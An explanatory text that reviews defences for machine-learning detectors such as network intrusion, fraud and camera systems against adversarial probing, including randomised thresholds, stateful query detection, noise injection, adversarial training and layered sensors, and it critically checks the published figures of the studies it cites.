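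How much a defender gains by randomising depends on what it gives up. In the earlier bank example, a thief could safely take up to 220 euros at a time. Suppose the bank picks a limit of 180 or 220 at random for each payment. A thief who wants no risk must stay within 180, and one who takes 220 is caught half the time, but the false alarm rate rises from 0.13% to about 1.2%. A fixed limit of 190 would produce about as many false alarms, so compared with that limit, randomising reduces what a cautious thief can take by only ten euros a payment.

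### Detecting the probing

Most searches for a detector's boundary involve many queries that differ only slightly. A *stateful defence* stores past queries and, if a new one is too similar to any of them, rejects it or bans the account that sent it.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes four such systems. The earliest kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, keeps one history for everybody. It rounds off an image's pixel values, converts many short segments of the image into *hashes* (compact digital fingerprints), and keeps 50 of them. Two images that share too many hashes count as similar. Blacklight's developers reported that it stopped every attack they tried. It clears its history about once a day, and they estimated that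 an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

Feng and colleagues then broke all four systems with the defences still on. Their adaptive attack raised success rates from close to 0% against the best defence to almost 100% on several data sets, using a reasonable number of queries. The weakness is that an attacker can learn something from each rejection about what the system treats as similar. Feng and colleagues also tried modifying the defences in several ways, but the attack kept a high success rate.

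Later proposals tried to assess more than the similarity of two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argued that comparing queries in pairs produces false alarms and is easy for an adaptive attacker to evade. *AdvQDet* (2024), another replacement, acknowledged that the 2023 attack had bypassed earlier systems.

The newest defence, by Lee and colleagues, first looks for groups of similar queries, using random choices hidden from the attacker. It then checks how the model's scores change over time within each group. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores should show a pattern that a run of similar but harmless images lacks. The operator can use this check even if users never see the scores.

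In their tests on sequences that mixed harmless and malicious queries, the system detected up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. They report corresponding figures of 97% and 42% for other leading systems. They also report that the system withstands the 2023 attack, but that attack was designed for earlier defences, and one designed for this system might do better. A 6% false alarm rate is still high. At that rate, if one sequence in 1,000 is an attack and the system detects every attack, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, so automatic bans would mostly affect innocent users.

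Stateful defences suit online services because every query passes through the operator's computers, and the operator can refuse to answer. They are harder to apply to security cameras, which must process everyone who comes into view. Ordinary footage also contains many near-duplicates, because consecutive frames look almost the same and the same people walk past every day. Lee and colleagues use surveillance video as an example of harmless material that a similarity check could mistake for an attack. At a door or checkpoint, a prober might make only three or four attempts, weeks apart and with different people. Someone who watches a building from across the street, or tests a purchased copy of a camera at home, sends the operator no queries to store.

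### Misleading the prober

Instead of refusing to answer, a system can give unreliable answers. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, designed such a defence against their own earlier attack, in which an intruder watches a network detector's response time and computer use. The defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning, watches the same signals. (The name is confusing, because nobody is tampering with training data.) When the signals shift suddenly, it works out which traffic features have moved furthest from normal and adds random noise to their values before the detector sees them. A 600-byte packet might become 603 bytes in the detector's records. The noise for feature *i* lies between −ε*ᵢ* and ε*ᵢ*, where

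ε*ᵢ* = ε(base) + *α*δ*ᵢ*

Here δ*ᵢ* is how far the feature has moved, and *α* sets how strongly the defence responds. A feature becomes noisier the more a prober manipulates it.

The researchers tested this with a random forest on simulated traffic from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They emphasise that accuracy rose in all three attack scenarios, but the share of attacks caught fell in all three.

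| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Attacks caught without the defence | Attacks caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the detector's behaviour | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a copy | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Searching for the boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

The first row shows how accuracy can mislead. About 10.9% of the connections in the test data were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 89.1% accurate, which is the same figure reported with the defence on. Accuracy rose because there were fewer false alarms, but the detector has almost stopped working. For the second row, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 89.1%, which doesn't match its table. The boundary test used only 100 connections before the defence was applied. If the researchers used the same 100 afterwards, the figures in the last row are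 impossible, since 90% accuracy allows only ten mistakes and a detector that catches 1% of attacks would miss dozens.

In a separate test, the defence triggered on 100 of 1.3 million connections, and the detector was 99.25% accurate, the same as with no attack and no defence. This shows that noise does little harm when the system rarely adds it, but it doesn't show that the defence protects the detector. The defence added at most 6% to the computing time.

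The reported results also don't measure how much the attacker learned, which the defence is supposed to reduce, and the three attacks didn't take the defence into account. An attacker who expected random noise could repeat each measurement 100 times and average the results to cut the noise to a tenth, though this would at least force them to send more traffic. Confusing a prober is a reasonable idea, but these results give an operator no reason to install this version.

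### Hardening the model

*Adversarial training* adds correctly labelled examples of disguised attacks to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise them. The protection depends on which disguises the defender thought of. In their review of earlier work, Ennaji and colleagues find that most such defences for network detectors rely on fixed, known attack patterns, have been tested only narrowly and take substantial resources to retrain. In the 2026 tests on networks of connected devices, adversarial training did not consistently help.

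In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues built TIKI-TAKA, a framework that tests network detectors and combines adversarial training with two other defences. They trained three neural networks of different designs on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and ran five existing black-box attacks against them. The attacks could change 22 timing and traffic-volume features by up to 20%, and they succeeded up to 35.7% of the time.

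The first defence was a vote in which a connection counted as harmless only if all three networks agreed. An attack that had succeeded 20.1% of the time against one of the networks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the vote. Voting needs no retraining, but the operator has to run three models instead of one.

For adversarial training, the researchers generated about 3.5 million disguised attacks and retrained all three networks. When the task was to separate harmful from harmless traffic, the average success rate of new attacks fell from about 23% to 17%. However, one attack's success rate against one of the networks rose by 12.5 percentage points, and 82% of the disguised attacks that had beaten the voting system before retraining still beat it afterwards.

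Retraining also made the voting system raise more false alarms. The share of its alarms that were real fell from 96.4% to 94.3%, while the share of attacks it caught barely changed. If the test data had the same mix of traffic as the full data set, the share of harmless traffic it flagged rose from about 0.7% to 1.1%. In that data set, 16% of the traffic was malicious. Attacks are much rarer on a real network, so nearly all alarms there would be false, and staff would get about 60% more of them after retraining.

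The third defence, a stateful query detector, was the most effective. It stored up to 500 recent connections from each internet address and raised an alarm when a new one was too close, on average, to its 200 nearest neighbours. It caught most attacks at the 201st query, the earliest it could, and cut the average success rate from 17% to about 5%. Most of the attacks that still got through needed only one query because the detector under attack already misclassified the undisguised traffic, which no defence against probing can fix.

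The query detector produced no false alarms on a simulated stream of ordinary traffic. But it checked each address separately, so an attacker with many addresses could keep each one below 200 queries. The five attacks were not designed to evade the query detector, and the researchers edited feature values instead of sending real traffic. Combining detectors can also fail badly against a thorough search, as it did in the later 5G tests.

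#### Features that are costly to fake

A detector is harder to evade if it relies on things the attacker can't change without giving something up. The size of a payment is one example, because a thief who lowers it steals less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the defender should choose at random among simple rules that each put a threshold on the attacker's benefit. Attackers then do best by imitating only the kinds of normal behaviour that benefit them most.

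One drawback of flagging large payments is that honest customers make them too. A feature that is hard to fake may separate harmful from harmless events less well than one that is easy to fake, in which case the detector will look worse in any test without an attacker. Better basic screening at airports avoids part of this problem because it applies to everyone.

Designers can also avoid relying too much on any one feature. Kumar and Mehta describe classifiers trained to keep working when an opponent deletes the most important features. Researchers tested these classifiers on spam and handwritten digits. Detectors that retrain themselves need separate protection against poisoned data, such as ANTIDOTE's use of medians.

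### Layering independent sensors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful events, and an alarm from either one is enough. The share that gets past both is

both miss = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful events. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and 1% of harmful events get past both. If they share a blind spot, the second misses everything the first did, so 10% still get through and the operator has paid for a detector that adds no protection. Using different software doesn't guarantee independence. In the TIKI-TAKA tests, between 22% and 90% of the disguised attacks that evaded one neural network also evaded another, depending on the pair and the task. At those rates, between 2.2% and 9% of harmful events would get past both detectors in this example.

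More detectors also mean more false alarms. In the next table, we assume that each detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, that all their errors are independent and that 1 event in 10,000 is harmful.

| Rule | Harmful events missed | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Alarm if either detector reacts | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Alarm only if both react | 19% | 0.01% | 45% |

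The second rule catches the most attacks but produces two false alarms for every real one. The third produces alarms that staff can believe, but it misses almost twice as many attacks as a single detector. An operator could use both rules, recording every reaction from any detector but sending a guard only when two react.

Even truly independent detectors offer less protection against an attacker who can test in private. If 1% of the possible versions of an attack get past both detectors, an attacker with copies of both would find one after about 100 random tries. Layering works best when the attacker can't test against all the layers together, or when the layers measure different physical things. For example, a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a camera has no effect on a door contact sensor.

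If a system adds up the match scores for a face and a fingerprint, an excellent fake of one can make up for a poor match on the other. Kumar and Mehta describe methods that also account for how secure each biometric is, and these resisted fakes better than ordinary ways of combining biometrics.

Sensors of different kinds can still fail together if they share a power supply, a network connection or a guard. At the National Gallery in Athens, one guard had to investigate alarms from several entry points. A second guard could have stayed with the paintings while he did this, whereas another sensor would have given him one more alarm to check.
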